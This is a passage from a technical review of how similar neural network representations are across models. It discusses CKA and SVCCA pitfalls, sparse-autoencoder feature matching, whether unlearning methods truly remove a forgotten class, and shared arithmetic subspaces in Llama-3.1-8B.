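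Later tests narrowed the claim. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, the tendency of more capable language models to resemble vision models more closely was much weaker with a million image–caption pairs and a small fixed number of neighbours. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that this trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that vision and language models remain much less alike than two models of the same modality. You et al. found that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the exact distances between them.

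Networks might also look alike because they have similar architectures and receive the same inputs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.612 between trained language models but 0.864 between models with random weights. Random layers can roughly preserve the geometry of their inputs, so two untrained networks may have similar representations without having learned anything. Shuffling the inputs can't rule this out, because this similarity also depends on pairing the inputs correctly.

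Whether a simple map can align vision and language models may depend on what is compared. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, found that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data and expect it to persist at any scale. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared how changes to the activations affect each model's output, rather than the activations themselves, and found that the two kinds of model agree approximately up to a rotation.

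### Shared attributes, offsets and rare words

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that the co-occurrence argument covers only certain contrastive learners. They propose instead that models agree on which attributes each object has. In their account, the representation of an object x is

f(x) = A(z ∘ m) + noise,

where z is a list of ones and zeros that marks the object's attributes, m gives each attribute a weight (∘ multiplies entry by entry), and each column of A is the direction that stands for one attribute. Only z is the same in every model.

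Suppose each object has four attributes with weights of 1/2, and the directions are perpendicular. Two objects that share three attributes have an inner product of 3/4, and two that share one have 1/4. An object's nearest neighbours are therefore the ones that share the most attributes with it, whichever directions the model uses. Different weights can still change the distances, which might explain why the trend in neighbour overlap survived calibration better than the trend in CKA.

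Directions that aren't quite perpendicular bias the inner products. Neighbours are formally guaranteed to match only if the number of attributes per object, multiplied by the largest overlap between two directions, is below about 1. In one set of measurements with 128 attributes per object, the average overlap was roughly 0.02 to 0.04. Even with this average in place of the largest overlap, the product is 2.5 to 5, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Neighbours may still match because overlaps of opposite sign partly cancel.

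To test their account, Bangachev and colleagues took 30 representations from 24 models of images, text or both. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each representation and described every object by its 32 to 128 most active features. On samples of 1,000 captioned photographs, the overlap between two representations' ten nearest neighbours was usually higher for the sparse features than for the original activations, by up to about 0.24. The increase was most consistent between models of different modalities.

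Sparsity may not account for all of this gain. The autoencoder first subtracts an offset that starts out as the average activation, and subtracting the average alone raised the overlap for every pair of models, by up to about 0.06. The gain is also limited to close neighbours. The appendices of *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* report that the overlap of 100 neighbours, a tenth of each sample, consistently fell with sparse features.

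Centring matters because the researchers find neighbours by cosine similarity, which depends on the position of the origin. In model A, input 1 is 53° from input 2 and 127° from input 3. If we add 10 to the first unit's activations, these angles become 9.5° and 2.4°, so input 3 replaces input 2 as the nearest neighbour. The next layer could undo this offset with its bias. Two models that arrange the inputs identically can therefore give an input different nearest neighbours if their offsets differ. Bangachev and colleagues subtract the mean to remove the offset, then rescale each representation to length 1.

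Their account also predicts more noise for things that a model has rarely seen. The error of an average over N examples typically shrinks like 1/√N, so a word a hundred times as rare should have about ten times the error. They sorted common English words by frequency into groups of 500 and compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. Overlap fell as the words became rarer, almost in a straight line when plotted against 1/√frequency. The trend held when they used only nouns or only words that every model treats as a single token. This fits the prediction, but rare words also differ from common ones in meaning, and each group has a different set of possible neighbours, which could also affect the overlap.

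Bangachev and colleagues also suggest that wider models look more alike because a wider layer has room for attribute directions that are closer to perpendicular, which reduces the bias. The learned directions did overlap less in wider models, but so do random directions, so this doesn't show that the smaller overlap makes the models more alike. Gröger and colleagues showed that chance explains at least part of the increase in similarity when it is measured with CKA. Shuffling the input pairs can separate the two explanations, because a smaller bias should raise the score only for correctly paired inputs.

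### Do different models learn the same features?

Bangachev and colleagues used sparse features to compare objects, whereas Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared the features themselves in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They represented the features as matrices in which each row is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstructed activations.

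SVCCA requires row i to mean the same thing in both matrices, but the order of an autoencoder's features is arbitrary. Lan and colleagues therefore paired the features first:

1. They ran the same text through both models and correlated every feature in one autoencoder with every feature in the other, token by token.
2. They paired each feature with its most correlated partner.
3. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose top tokens had no word in common.
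4. They removed pairings in which several features shared one partner.

SVCCA scores depend heavily on how features are paired. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 for paired features and 0.009 for random pairs. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two models and found a maximum of 0.73 with one-to-one pairs and 0.69 when features could share a partner. In both studies, middle layers were the most alike.

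This procedure selects features by when they are active and then compares their directions, so it isn't circular. Some sets of features with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 had an SVCCA score of only 0.03. But the score describes only the feature pairs that pass the filters, typically about 20% of them. In a comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, only 7% passed, and the score was 0.3.

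The random scores suggest a further limitation. Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features for particular concepts. The results here are for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m. The last column gives the average absolute correlation between two unrelated patterns over n features, about 0.8/√(n − 1).

| Concept | Features | SVCCA, paired | SVCCA, shuffled | One chance correlation |
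|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last two columns are almost identical, which suggests that these scores compare just one direction from each model. With ten directions, the shuffled score for the 228 time features would be about 0.18 instead of 0.05. If the scores do compare just one direction, the 0.83 for emotions shows only that the two models share one leading pattern.

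The whole-layer scores may have the same limitation. Representational similarity analysis, which uses the distances between all the features, gave only 0.195 for the pair of Gemma layers that scored 0.70. Both scores are far above chance, but 0.195 probably better reflects how similar the overall arrangements are. The rotation study of sparse autoencoders likewise found only moderate agreement between individual features.

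### Has an unlearned model really forgotten?

Researchers can also compare a model with altered versions of itself, as in the Gromov–Wasserstein study that found where fine-tuning had changed BERT. *Erased, but Not Gone* applies this idea to machine unlearning, which is meant to remove the influence of some training data without retraining the whole model. Researchers usually test unlearning by checking whether the model still gives correct outputs for the removed data.

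In the main experiment, the researchers removed one class, aeroplanes, from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained ten models without that class, plus one more as a control. They measured linear CKA between each model's last hidden layer and those of the ten retrained models, separately for the forgotten class and the remaining classes. They also froze each model and trained a linear classifier, or probe, on its activations with the labels of all ten classes. The table shows five of the seven unlearning methods.

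| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | CKA, forgotten class | CKA, other classes | Probe accuracy on forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.2% |
| Retrained control | 0% | 0.800 | 0.926 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 0.819 | 46.0% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | 0.786 | 74.7% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 0.897 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.627 | 0.915 | 83.4% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 0.017 | 0.044 | 54.2% |

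All five methods succeeded when judged by accuracy on the forgotten class. But CKA between pairs of retrained models was about 0.78 to 0.84 on this class, and all seven methods scored below that range. SCRUB and Amnesiac were further from the retrained models than the original model was before unlearning.

Damage to the representation also lowers CKA, so a low CKA doesn't mean that a model still contains the data. UNSIR has the lowest CKA because it badly damaged the model, whose accuracy on the other nine classes fell to 28%. The probe tests for remaining information more directly. It gives 45% even for the retrained model, because features learned from other classes partly separate aeroplanes. Only the excess over 45% therefore suggests incomplete forgetting. SCRUB did best on this test and POUR-P did worst, although POUR-P has a higher CKA than SCRUB.

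The researchers then fine-tuned the models on five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs (passes through the data) until accuracy on that class reached 90%. SSD took 25–35 epochs, compared with 44–48 for the seven retrained models that reached 90%. SCRUB took 4–5, but lost all its accuracy on the other classes. Amnesiac never reached 90%, despite its high probe accuracy. Which method forgets best depends on the test, but each test shows differences between models that all have zero accuracy on the forgotten class.

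This can happen when the last layer of weights W has a direction z with Wz = 0. Adding z to the activations of every forgotten image then changes none of the outputs, but a probe could use z to pick those images out. CKA on the forgotten images alone would also miss this change, because centring removes a constant offset. Zero accuracy therefore can't establish that a model has forgotten. Whether that matters depends on what access people have to the model, since someone with the weights can train a probe or fine-tune the model, but someone who sees only the outputs can't.

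The choice of measure also affects how large the gap looks. With SVCCA, the unlearned models appeared closer to the retrained control, partly because the retrained models were less similar to each other. The choice of layer matters too. In the first three of the four layers tested, even the original model had a CKA of about 0.9 with the retrained one, so comparing only those layers would have shown little.

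Another of their measures is harder to interpret. They averaged each model's activations for the forgotten images, then took the cosine between the shift from the original average to the unlearned one and the shift from the original average to the retrained one. The cosines were high, from 0.70 to 0.93, but both shifts start from the same point, which alone makes them partly alike. If the three averages were perpendicular to each other and equally long, the cosine would be 0.5.

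### Do different tasks share a subspace?

Principal angles can also compare tasks within one model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* used them to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?"

The researchers first found the subspace that carries each variable, such as the starting month. They ran the model on "two months after April" and replaced the part of its activations inside a candidate subspace with the same part from "six months after October". They adjusted the subspace until the model answered "December", which is two months after October. At layer 18, such replacements worked in 93–99% of test cases for the starting month, weekday or hour.

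Although the subspaces were trained separately for each task, those for the answer overlapped far more than random 16-dimensional subspaces did. But this baseline may be too easy to beat. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosines between random pairs average 16/4,096, so a typical cosine is only about 0.06. The search for each subspace started within the directions that carried 90% of the variance. If the tasks shared 100 such directions, random subspaces within them would have a typical cosine of 0.4. Drawing the random subspaces from the high-variance directions would be a fairer test.

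Moving activations between the tasks gave stronger evidence that they share a mechanism. When the researchers moved activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the second month, because 14 minus 12 is 2. At layer 18, this kind of replacement gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. In the other direction, moving activations from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14. Llama therefore seems to add the numbers and then convert the sum into a month. Switching off 28 neurons in layer 18 cut its accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

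Llama arranges the months in a circle, but at the position where it computes the answer, the circle appears reliably only in layers 22–25, after the addition. The geometry alone could have suggested a different mechanism, in which Llama finds the answer by moving around the circle.

Principal angles also can't show how two tasks use a shared subspace. The replacements between weekdays and addition worked best when the researchers assumed that Monday stands for 5 instead of 1, although they don't fully understand how Llama numbers the days. The angles between the subspaces would be the same whichever number Monday stood for.
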